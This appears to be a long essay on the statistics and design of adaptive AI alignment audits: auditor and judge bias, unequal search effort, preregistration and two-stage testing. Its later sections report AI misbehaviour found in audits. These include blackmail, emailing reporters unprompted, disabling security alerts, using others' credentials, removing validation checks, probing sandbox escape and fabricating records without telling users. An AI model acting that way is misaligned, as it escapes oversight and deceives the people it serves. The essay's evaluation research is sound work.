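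Neutral follow-ups are hard to write. "Are you sure?" implies doubt, and even "Tell me more about that" can suggest the last answer was incomplete. A plain request for the final answer is safer, as long as the wording is identical in every condition. Pushback can increase the number of "no" answers regardless of what "no" means, so the evaluator should also reverse the question in half the runs and ask whether the model always tells users about its mistakes.

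An evaluator can't remove the whole conversation when the final question refers to it. For example, a target can't check whether line 23 is right without the invoice. The evaluator can instead delete only the follow-ups and keep the invoice and the target's original figure, as Huang and Zhang did in their control.

An answer given without follow-ups isn't necessarily true, since it may be the approved answer that the target would give to any questionnaire. Comparing answers with and without follow-ups is much more informative when the evaluator knows the facts. Suppose a neutral request leads the target to admit errors on 40% of faulty lines and 5% of correct ones. If pointed follow-ups raise these rates to 75% and 8%, they mostly help the target find real errors. If they raise them to 75% and 40%, both rates have risen by 35 points, so the follow-ups have made the target more likely to admit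 errors but no better at telling faulty lines from correct ones.

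## Hidden choices in an adaptive evaluation and the errors they cause

Even an auditor that never leads the target can produce a misleading result. Suppose two teams run the invoice test on the same model. One team's auditor tries 10 invoices and never sees the model hide an error, while the other's tries 50 and sees it once. The first team reports that the model is honest, and the second reports that it conceals its mistakes. Both teams are reporting in good faith, but a reader who doesn't know how many invoices each tried can't tell why they disagree. The number of invoices is a hidden degree of freedom, a choice that affects the result but that the evaluator neither fixed in advance nor reported.

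In psychology, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. In *False-Positive Psychology*, they used them to produce evidence that listening to a song makes people younger, which is impossible. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040). The researchers got this result by leaving themselves undisclosed choices about how to collect and analyse the data.

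They also simulated experiments in which no effect existed, so that a standard test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures raised this to 9.5%. The option of adding 10 people to each group raised it to 7.7%, an optional adjustment for gender to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three conditions to 12.6%. With all four choices available, the rate was 60.7%.

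A test's usual error rates can fail even when a researcher acts in good faith and runs only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the choices, such as which cases to exclude. The usual error rates hold if the researcher fixes φ beforehand, but not if they try many values of φ and report the best result, which most people would recognise as fishing. Gelman and Loken think researchers more often run a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but would have made different choices if the data had looked different.

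An evaluator might decide what counts as dishonesty after reading a few transcripts of the invoice test. The target sometimes corrects a figure without comment, so the evaluator counts silent corrections as hiding an error. If the target had blamed the user instead, the evaluator would have counted that. Each definition is sensible, but an evaluator is much more likely to find some kind of dishonesty than one kind chosen in advance.

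### The auditor and its scenarios

A stronger auditor usually finds more misbehaviour, but its strength depends heavily on its instructions. With an early version of Petri's instructions, o4-mini brought out much more misaligned behaviour than the other auditors did. After Anthropic changed the instructions, no auditor was clearly the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded as if it were the target in about 10% of its transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. A target that only Gemini had audited might have looked better because of these errors.

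The effect also depends on the target. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing Claude Sonnet models in particular, so an evaluator can't correct for a strong auditor by subtracting the same amount from every score. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) therefore treats each pairing of auditor and target as a separate case. It also found that results can be sensitive to the background material an auditor receives.

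*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) measured the effect of changing both the model that writes the scenarios and the judge. It tested Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model, for encouragement of self-harm.

| Scenario writer | Judge | Presence of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6% |

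Changing only the judge lowered the figure by 3.5 points, and changing only the writer lowered it by 1.8. Changing both lowered it by 9.9 points, nearly twice the sum of the separate changes. Every combination still found the behaviour most of the time, so the paper is reasonable to call its results stable. But a figure near 100% has little room to rise, and the same changes could matter more for a less common behaviour.

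The choice of seeds can change which of two models scores worse. Suppose model F misbehaves in 30% of scenarios about misuse and 5% of those about whistleblowing, while model G does so in 10% and 20%. With 80 misuse seeds and 20 whistleblowing seeds, F's overall rate is 25% and G's is 12%. With 20 misuse seeds and 80 whistleblowing seeds, F's rate is 10% and G's is 18%. Petri's first release had 111 seeds. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has over 170 and lets users run all of them or a subset, so two Petri scores may come from quite different tests.

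### How hard the auditor tries

Longer conversations give a target more chances to fail. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe simulated users who seemed to have delusional beliefs. The target models generally pushed back at first and suggested that the user seek help, but some became encouraging after the user ignored this advice for a few turns. An audit limited to two turns would have missed the change. Extra turns can also reduce failures, as in Bloom's tests of self-preference, where they gave models a chance to take back a biased choice.

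The number of attempts has a more predictable effect. The table shows the probability of finding at least one failure in n independent attempts, calculated with the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Behaviour occurs in 0.5% of attempts | In 2% | In 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 89% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If two identical models each show a behaviour in 2% of attempts, but one gets 10 attempts and the other gets 50, there is a 52% chance that only the more heavily tested model shows it and a 7% chance that only the other does. An evaluator looking for 30 behaviours that are all this common would find, on average, between 5 and 6 in the first model and 19 in the second. Unequal effort can even make the better model look worse. A model with a rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of showing the behaviour in 50 attempts, while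 a model with a rate of 2% has only an 18% chance in 10.

Finding a behaviour at least once does not show how often a model misbehaves. After 500 attempts, an evaluator will almost certainly have seen the behaviour in a model with a rate of 20% and will probably have seen it in one with a rate of 0.5%, which is 40 times lower. A report that the behaviour was not found also needs to state the number of attempts, because seeing nothing in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

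Real attempts are rarely independent. If a behaviour appears every time with 2% of seeds and never with the rest, 50 attempts with one randomly chosen seed have only a 2% chance of finding it. Dependence can also raise the chance of success, as when an auditor learns from its failures and its later attempts become more likely to succeed. To show the effort involved, Huang and colleagues report each method's success rate together with the number of queries it sent to the target.

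Stopping at the first success causes a different error. Suppose the auditor stops when the behaviour appears on attempt N, and the evaluator reports 1/N as the rate. Over many such audits, the average estimate is

−p · ln(p) / (1 − p).

If the true rate is 2%, the estimate averages about 8%, four times too high. An early success gives a very high estimate (100% if it comes on the first attempt), and the low estimates from late successes don't cancel it out.

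Dividing all the successes by all the attempts fixes this only if every seed is equally likely to bring out the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour appears in 10% of attempts with half the seeds and in 1% with the others. The average rate across seeds is 5.5%. But the auditor needs about 10 attempts to succeed with an easy seed and 100 with a hard one, so the combined figure is 2 successes in 110 attempts, or 1.8%. Stopping at the first success can make the rate look too high or too low, depending on how the evaluator combines the results.

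Evaluators can also bias a comparison by deciding when to stop the whole study. In one simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher began with 10 people in each of two groups, added people to both, tested for significance after each addition, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 people per group. This researcher found a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. An evaluator who keeps adding audits until two models differ significantly does the same thing.

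If the auditor can roll back a conversation, the evaluator also has to decide which branches count. Counting only the worst-scoring branch raises the score even if the target behaves equally well in all of them, because judges aren't consistent. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge's random error then has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the highest score among five equally good branches will be about 1 point too high on average.

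### The judge and the published transcripts

An evaluator needs a threshold to turn scores into a rate. Bloom counts scores of 7 or more out of 10, while Anthropic's whistleblowing experiments with Petri counted only 9s and 10s. Raising the threshold may lower some models' rates much more than others. Suppose that, out of 100 transcripts each, model H has 25 that score at least 7 and 5 that score at least 9, while model J has 15 and 12. Raising the threshold from 7 to 9 would make J look worse than H instead of better.

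Judges also make mistakes, and a long search gives them more opportunities. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one if it reads 50 of them, and more than a 99% chance if it reads 500. A long enough search will therefore seem to find a behaviour that the target doesn't have, unless someone reads the flagged transcripts. If training rewards the auditor for flagged transcripts, the auditor may learn to produce harmless conversations that the judge wrongly flags.

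Agreement between judges doesn't rule this out. *The Stability Trap* (2026) studied models that judged whether a response had followed its instructions, and found that their verdicts were highly stable, more so for subjective instructions than for objective ones. The paper raises the possibility that the judges were defaulting to "yes" rather than evaluating the responses.

Some judges seem to rate their own model family leniently. As one of Petri's judges, GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic calls this slight evidence of bias. o4-mini rated all models leniently and tended to give either a 1 or a 10, so Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge.

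A judge may rank its own answers higher because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates bias from quality by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge in the main test ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to favour answers like their own even without author labels.

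The bias isn't universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle images as well as text, found a positive bias in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. The bias may also extend beyond model families, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that function similarly to them. Most of this research tests how judges choose the better answer, so it is only indirect evidence about how they judge misbehaviour.

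Averaging several judges dilutes the bias but can disadvantage families without a judge. Petri's original five judges were two Claude models, two OpenAI models and one Gemini model. If each took 1 point off the misalignment scores of its own family, the average would fall by 0.4 points for Claude and OpenAI models and 0.2 points for Gemini models, but would not change for Grok models. *Audit tools of the trade* avoided this by using three judges from families that had no auditor or target in the study. The researchers had planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 alone but changed the plan because it often refused to judge. The change was sensible but depended on the data, and readers can take it into account because the paper reports it.

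Finally, the evaluator decides which transcripts to show. The worst of 1,000 transcripts will usually look worse than the worst of 100 from the same model, and readers tend to remember the transcript longer than the number. Bowman and colleagues illustrate most of their findings with excerpts they describe as representative of many similar conversations, but for one set of 50 open-ended investigations per model, they report the most concerning findings. Both kinds of evidence are useful if readers know which kind they are seeing.

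### When each target gets a different test

In an adaptive audit, two scores may differ because the targets behave differently or because one had a harder conversation.

In an extreme case, an evaluator builds a test entirely from one model's failures. Suppose models K and L each fail 10 of 100 questions, and 4 of the questions they fail are the same. On a test made of K's ten failures, K scores 0% and L scores 60%. On a test made of L's failures, the scores are reversed. The models got the same score on the original questions, so each new score mainly reflects whose failures the evaluator collected.

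Researchers ran into this problem before auditing agents existed, when they began building question sets to defeat particular models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn as the adversary, the model to be defeated. They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, then removed the questions the classifiers usually got right. On the full set of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90%. On the set filtered using the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would have scored about 33%.

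The filtered sets were harder for almost every model, but the ranking of models changed with the adversary. A model built from the same base model as the adversary nearly always fell several places and never rose. Some of the other changes in rank may be noise, because strong adversaries pushed all the MNLI scores into a narrow range. Filtering with stronger adversaries also left a larger share of questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on.

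Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same unfairness in questions that people had written to fool a model. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on two rounds of questions aimed at it, while most other models scored close to chance.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that such tests reward models for being "different without being better". A new model can rank first by making fewer errors than the adversary, or just by making different ones. The filtering also removes questions that test skills the adversary already has, so a new model is not penalized for lacking those skills. Bowman and Dahl see more promise in occasional competitions that measure how much effort it takes to find valid failures in each of several systems.

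A modern auditing agent searches each target separately, which is fairer than testing every model on one model's failures. But the comparison is only valid if the agent searches all of them equally well. Developers usually refine an auditor by reading its transcripts with the models they have at hand, so it may be harder on those models and their relatives, as the filtered sets were.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines whether repeatedly searching for errors leads to better models. In the process it analyses, developers train a model, annotators find its errors, and the developers add these errors to the data for the next model. The paper assumes that the annotators find errors perfectly and that each model fails on at most a share ε of its training data. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error rate on the order of ε², as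 long as the starting data resemble the cases of interest. If ε is 5%, this is about 0.25%, ignoring constant factors.

More rounds may not help, because a new model can fail again on cases that earlier models had learned and still be 95% accurate on the latest data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however the developers weight the rounds, there are problems on which the error can stay above ε²/8 forever. In their simulations on an image dataset and a sentence-inference dataset, the error also levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. It reduces the error to the order of ε³, or about 0.0125% in the example, but takes nine rounds of searching by annotators.

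This theory is about training data, so it doesn't show whether an audit of a finished model is accurate. It matters for developers who train on the failures from each audit and then audit again, because they might keep finding new failures after the model has stopped improving overall. Shirali and colleagues also show that when more than a share ε of the cases have random labels, those cases soon make up a substantial part of the data, because no model can reliably get them right. An auditor searching for failures could similarly keep returning to cases that its judge scores wrongly.

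### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Bowman and colleagues report Anthropic's results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. They write that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", too many for any one team to explore. They prioritised broad impressions of each model's behaviour over precise comparisons between the companies because their tools couldn't run OpenAI's o3-pro, they couldn't use tests that rely on models' private reasoning, and they had more access to and experience with Claude.

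The auditor was a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals, and the judge was Claude Opus 4. The targets had to call tools in a text format that the researchers had optimised for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. The judge didn't see the targets' names, but the medical study suggests that hiding them does little to reduce any bias.

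These choices could have favoured Claude, yet o3 did as well as or better than the Claude models on most of the tests. A bias towards Claude can't explain that result, though it might have made o3's advantage look smaller. The advantage disappeared with another auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that had no list of scenarios and looked for any concerning behaviour. The two agents may have measured different things, since the open-ended agent mainly found prompts that led to harmful information. Still, a reader who saw only one set of results could have misjudged how robust o3's lead was.

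One transcript shows how an auditor's improvisation can make a test easier to fail. GPT-4.1 was controlling a city's water supply during a drought and discovered that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. In its reasoning, the auditor mentioned the possibility of alerting the public, and it then added a file of press contacts to the output of one of GPT-4.1's tools. GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters. Bowman and colleagues call the addition "somewhat gratuitous". Another target in the same scenario might never have received the file, and would have scored better for that reason alone.

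They conclude the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on which behaviours a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 seeds covered. But they think clear differences between models generally reflect differences in behaviour. This seems reasonable for large gaps that persist with several auditors, but o3's lead did not meet that standard.

The researchers also hand-built a set of single-turn scenarios around Claude's known problems, which they had to modify for o3 and o4-mini. Because of these changes, the blackmail rates for o3 (9% of samples) and o4-mini (1%) aren't directly comparable with those of the other models. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating such results as "existence proofs" that a model will do something for certain prompts, rather than as measurements of how misaligned it is.

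### The choices inside a static test

Static tests also contain hidden choices. Someone has to write and select the items, decide how to score the answers and choose which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks. Luck will put each of them ahead on about 10, and a developer who reports only those 10 will appear to have won every time. Bowman and Dahl, who defend static benchmarks, acknowledge that when no benchmark is trustworthy, specialists can pick evaluation settings that hide a lack of progress. The way items are presented can also affect scores. GPT-4's personality scores moved by about one standard deviation depending on how many items were in each prompt.

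Fixed items can also be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an automated search for defects against 24 problems that experts had identified in BIXBench, a benchmark for AI agents. The search's measured success depended partly on which model judged whether it had found exactly the same problems as the experts. There were 20 matches with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

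Adaptive evaluation moves some choices to a different step, so that someone writes seeds instead of test items. Other choices affect both kinds of evaluation. A judge's threshold, for example, matters as much for a fixed set of free-text answers as for an audit. The filtered question sets of Phang and colleagues are static once finished, but their contents depend on a hidden choice of adversary.

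Adaptive evaluation requires more choices than static evaluation. For a static conversation with 16 prompts, the evaluator chooses 16 prompts. If an adaptive auditor distinguishes only two kinds of reply at each turn, its rule for choosing prompts over 16 turns must cover every sequence of replies, or up to 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 prompts. Any one transcript shows only 16 of them, so publishing it doesn't reveal what the auditor would have asked if the target had answered differently. The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts to allow, which branches to keep and when to stop, whereas a static test's list of items usually settles these choices.

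We think unequal search effort is the most serious of these additions, because it can make identical models look very different even if the auditor and judge are perfect. It is also among the easiest to disclose, since software can count every attempt.

An evaluator can run an automated auditor, with the same instructions, on a model known not to have the behaviour and see how often it still reports a problem. Gelman and Loken had no such test for the human researchers they criticised, and could only guess what those researchers would have done with different data. The test covers the auditor's choices during a conversation, but not changes the evaluator makes after seeing the results, such as rewriting the seeds or replacing the judge.

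## Protocols that combine adaptive search with fixed measurement

An evaluator can avoid many of these errors by separating the search for a failure from the measurement of how often it occurs. In a two-stage design, an auditor first searches adaptively and may roll back, retry and follow up on anything the target says. The evaluator then turns the failure into a fixed test and runs it on every model to estimate the failure's rate, using cases that were not part of the search.

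Evaluators already use versions of this design. According to Anthropic, AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The invoice test in two stages

Suppose an auditor looks for ways to make model M hide its errors and tries 40 follow-up messages on 10 errors each. In the most effective message, the user says that the customer is delighted with the quick reply, then asks about the faulty line. M hides 5 of the 10 errors after this message. The evaluator shouldn't report a rate of 50%, because this message stood out partly by luck. If all 40 messages had a true rate of 18%, the highest observed rate among them would still average about 47%.

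To address the same problem in capability tests, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends adjusting prompts on one set of items and reporting results from another. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members, and lists failure to separate the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes. The final measurement in the invoice test therefore needs invoices that the auditor has never used.

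The evaluator also needs a way to ask about a specific error without waiting for the target to make one, and can do this by planting the error. Each conversation contains an invoice and an answer, presented as the target's own, in which one line omits a discount. The user then sends a message about that line, worded the same way in every conversation. Planting gives every model errors of the same difficulty, which makes it easier to compare a weak model with a strong one. But a model may treat a planted error differently from its own, so the evaluator should also test some of the target's real errors. Using only real errors would require many more invoices. If the target makes a mistake on one invoice in five, collecting 400 mistakes takes about 2,000 invoices.

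To estimate a rate near p with a 95% margin of error m, the evaluator needs roughly

n = p(1 − p) · (1.96 / m)².

With p = 20% and m = 4 points, n is 384, so the evaluator prepares 400 invoices. Each appears in three versions, giving 1,200 conversations per model. Before running them, the evaluator decides that defending the wrong figure or changing it without comment counts as hiding the error. The table shows invented results for M and a second model, N.

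| Fixed test, 400 conversations per cell | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the error after a neutral question | 6% | 9% |
| Hides the error when the customer is delighted | 18% | 11% |
| Admits an error on a correct line when the customer is delighted | 3% | 15% |

The 95% interval for M's rate with a delighted customer is

0.18 ± 1.96 · √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400), or 14.2% to 21.8%.

The praise raises M's rate of hiding errors by 12 points (interval 7.6 to 16.4) and N's by 2 (−2.2 to 6.2). N often admits to errors that don't exist, which is a different weakness. M does worse under praise, but the auditor looked for weaknesses only in M. To rank the two models fairly, the evaluator would have to search N just as hard and build the fixed test from both sets of failures.

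The formula for the interval fails when a model never hides an error, because it gives a margin of zero. The upper 95% limit is then about 3/n, or 0.75% for 400 conversations. The interval is also too narrow if the 400 invoices are variations on a few templates. With k invoices per template and a correlation ρ between outcomes from the same template, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

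If invoices from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, 20 templates with 20 invoices each provide only about as much information as 138 independent invoices, and the margin on M's rate grows from 3.8 to 6.4 points. NIST, the US standards institute, demonstrated a more flexible approach to uncertainty in its report AI 800-3, which analysed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can account for differences between items.

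M's 18% rate applies to conversations that combine an invoice error with a delighted customer. If one real conversation in 200 is of this kind, M would hide such an error in about 0.09% of all conversations. The fixed test can't measure how common these conversations are, so that figure has to come from observing real use.

### How OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence

In its December 2026 post *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes using fixed tests for known risks, observation of real use, and auditor agents that search for new failures.

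OpenAI's fixed tests cover failures such as bypassing an explicit denial, hiding obstacles from users, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Keeping the tests fixed lets OpenAI compare generations of models and notice when a known problem returns. However, the tests cannot reveal a problem that nobody has written a test for, and models may recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI points out that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. Scores may therefore differ between generations partly because of a change in how often models recognise the tests.

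OpenAI also monitors models during training and while its own staff use them. In one case, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. An evaluator would probably not have written that scenario in advance. But users and tasks change over time, which complicates comparisons between models, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. Monitors also miss some misbehaviour, and a safeguard that blocks an action prevents OpenAI from seeing what the agent would have done next.

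The auditor agents get considerable computing power. They change a task or its environment, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and trying to get outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to recover lost data. Models also fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI uses such failures to test whether its safeguards would catch them.

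According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the post, audit results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. OpenAI lists the failures without saying how many attempts it took to find them, so each is evidence only that some model behaved that way at least once.

OpenAI wants auditing to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Much of the evidence in such an argument would presumably come from audits that found nothing. To judge these audits, a reader would need to know how hard the auditors searched and whether they can find problems that researchers have planted.

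When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a new fixed test from it. It then uses that test to compare models and try out fixes.

### Keeping the new test useful

Once a finding becomes a fixed test, developers can game it again. Suppose M's developer trains the model on similar cases and the rate in the delighted-customer test falls from 18% to 3%. An auditor then repeats the original search, again with 200 seeds, and 27% of seeds lead M to hide an error, compared with 30% before the training. This 3-point fall has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is not clear evidence that M has become more honest under other kinds of pressure.

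We think repeating the search is the best way to check a fix, because the developer can't have trained on the exact follow-ups. But it takes as much work as the original search, so developers may do it only for important failures.

Evaluators can also hide the items. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding items prevents memorisation, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Hidden items are also no better than fresh ones against a model that has learned the approved answers, and a developer that logs prompts will have the items after the first test.

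Outside assessors can examine private tests without publishing them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Transluce, which will look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. The blog thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers the access too limited. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, and Transluce won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

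Retiring an item once developers have trained on similar cases removes a compromised item, but it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. The evaluator can link the two by giving both sets of items to the same model. Rotation delays the exposure of items by drawing a different sample from a large pool for each release. If each release uses 400 of 4,000 invoices at random, ten releases will expose about 65% of the pool. Software can easily generate a pool of this size for invoices, but not for believable scenarios in which a model discovers fraud.

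### When the measurement itself has to adapt

Some failures, such as defending a citation the model has just invented, are hard to turn into fixed prompts. For these, the evaluator can keep the auditor fixed instead of the prompts, allow one conversation branch per case, and count the failures. The resulting failure rate is specific to that auditor.

**Registering the follow-up policy.** The evaluator records the auditor's model version, instructions, seeds, scoring rules and stopping rule before testing begins. This prevents the evaluator from changing them in response to the results, but also from fixing a bad instruction halfway through. Researchers already register fixed tests of language models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes freezing the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in a file with a digital fingerprint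 that reveals any later edit. The software also stops if a provider returns a different model than the one registered.

Registration lets readers see the effect of deviations, though it doesn't prevent them. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important clinical information, planned to exclude empty replies but instead scored GPT-5.2's as harmful omissions. The paper compares the two analyses and shows that under the registered plan, the expected result held for five of the six models, all except GPT-5.2.

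A strict plan can limit what a study can conclude. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers had registered a rule that any recorded deviation would make every claim in a study "descriptive only", and one deviation ruled out confirmatory conclusions from that study.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a stronger version. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, and ran it on six models released afterwards, so they couldn't have tuned it to those models. An evaluator could likewise freeze an auditor and commit to running it on the next release, although a new model might recognise the old auditor more easily.

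Giving every target the same number of attempts keeps one from looking better because it was searched less. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran all 181 seeds once with each of two auditors, or 362 conversations per target. Effort can still differ, because an auditor that can roll back may try several branches on one target and only one on another. Meridian Labs' version of Petri lets users cap the number of turns and switch off rollback. The evaluator could instead give each target the same number of queries. Either limit may end the search before it finds a failure in a model that rarely fails.

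Researchers can also register in advance how much effort a study will use. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which tests how well language models check work they didn't produce, the researchers fixed a budget and stopping rule before the first model call in each study that used models, with two exceptions.

**Complete logs.** Recording every branch lets others count attempts and look for cases the evaluator left out. Tool outputs belong in the log too. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, error messages revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, 2026). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies missing context as the most common obstacle to analysing logs. An audit log should therefore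 include abandoned branches and the judge's outputs. Publishing complete logs would reveal the test to developers, so a trusted outsider may have to hold some of them privately.

**Several auditors and judges.** Petri 2.0's two auditors came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If a difference between targets appears with every auditor, it is less likely to come from one auditor's habits. But each extra auditor adds a full set of conversations, and models from different companies may share blind spots. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* used GPT-6 Astra to review reports written by another company's model. The paper warns that the defects most likely to survive are those that look right to a language model. Astra was also a subject of some of the studies, so the paper advises reading those results as self-assessed.

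An evaluator can hide the target's name from the judge, as Anthropic did in its exchange with OpenAI. This takes almost no effort but may remove little bias, because the judge can still recognize a familiar writing style. The evaluator can also hide which kind of follow-up the target received by showing the judge only the final answer and the facts needed to check it.

### Measuring what adaptation adds

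To test whether adaptive follow-ups are worth the extra effort, an evaluator can randomly assign each invoice to fixed or adaptive follow-ups. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in hidden errors from 18% to 28% requires about 275 invoices in each group.

Random assignment matters because auditors otherwise ask follow-ups where they expect them to be useful. Su and colleagues had this problem when they interviewed people. Predictions that cited a follow-up answer had an accuracy of 0.445, compared with 0.397 for those that cited only core answers. But models that had never seen a follow-up also did better on the questions in the first group, so the follow-ups may have added nothing.

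*PsyInterviewee* (2026) comes close to a controlled comparison using language models. It gave simulated patients a short warm-up, then continued from the same history in three branches, with a neutral, pressuring or comforting interviewer. Each branch ended with the same neutral questions, which tested whether the interviewer's earlier manner affected the answers. This isolates the effect of manner, but a test of adaptation would also need a branch with fixed follow-ups.

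A difference in results between fixed and adaptive follow-ups could have two causes. The auditor may benefit from reacting to the target, or it may write more effective messages than those in the fixed script. A yoked control, a design from experimental psychology, can help separate these. In the original version, two animals receive the same rewards or shocks at the same times, but only the first animal's behaviour affects when they come. With language models, the evaluator records the auditor's messages to one copy of the target and replays them to a second copy, regardless of how the second copy responds.

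Suppose M hides 18% of errors with fixed follow-ups, 30% with live adaptive ones, and 28% when the adaptive messages are replayed to a second copy of M. The replayed messages work nearly as well as the live ones, so the evaluator can turn them into a fixed test. If the replay gives 19% instead, adapting to M's answers probably matters. But the rate could also be lower because some messages no longer fit, such as a reply to an explanation that the second copy never gave. Such misfits are more likely when the messages are replayed to a different model.

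OpenAI has done something similar on a large scale. It took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, had five of its models write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. Each model answered a user who had been responding to a different model. But OpenAI wanted to see whether public chats reveal the same failures as private ones, and only the last reply was new. A yoked test of follow-ups would replay several turns and compare the result with live conversations.

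### What official guidance covers

Much of the 2026 guidance from official bodies concerns capability tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice, including having a draft report approved before the evaluator starts working with the model. It also recommends keeping full logs and documenting every prompt change and its effect. If a model's output states that it is being tested, evaluators should report this with the results. But the network's guidance excludes propensity tests and adversarial probing, so it applies to audits only by analogy.

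In January, NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In their comments, researchers at Princeton University quoted the draft's statement that it focuses on measuring capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to other properties, and urged NIST to widen the scope. A second draft, covered in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. This method suits the choice between adaptive and fixed tests better than a single standard test would.

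The guide by Dubois and colleagues, whose authors include staff of AISI and its US counterpart, covers propensities. They advise researchers to read transcripts before defining what to count, then turn a broad question into specific signals. Their keyword search for refusals missed many because models worded their refusals in different ways. In an adaptive audit, this exploratory reading belongs in the search stage, before the evaluator freezes the scoring rules.

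The EU's code of practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network's guidance. An adaptive audit could reasonably count as reproducible if a second evaluator runs the same frozen auditor on new cases and gets a similar rate. Matching transcripts can't be the standard, because the target and auditor may both word their messages differently each time.

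### Choosing a design for the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable design | What to report |
|---|---|---|
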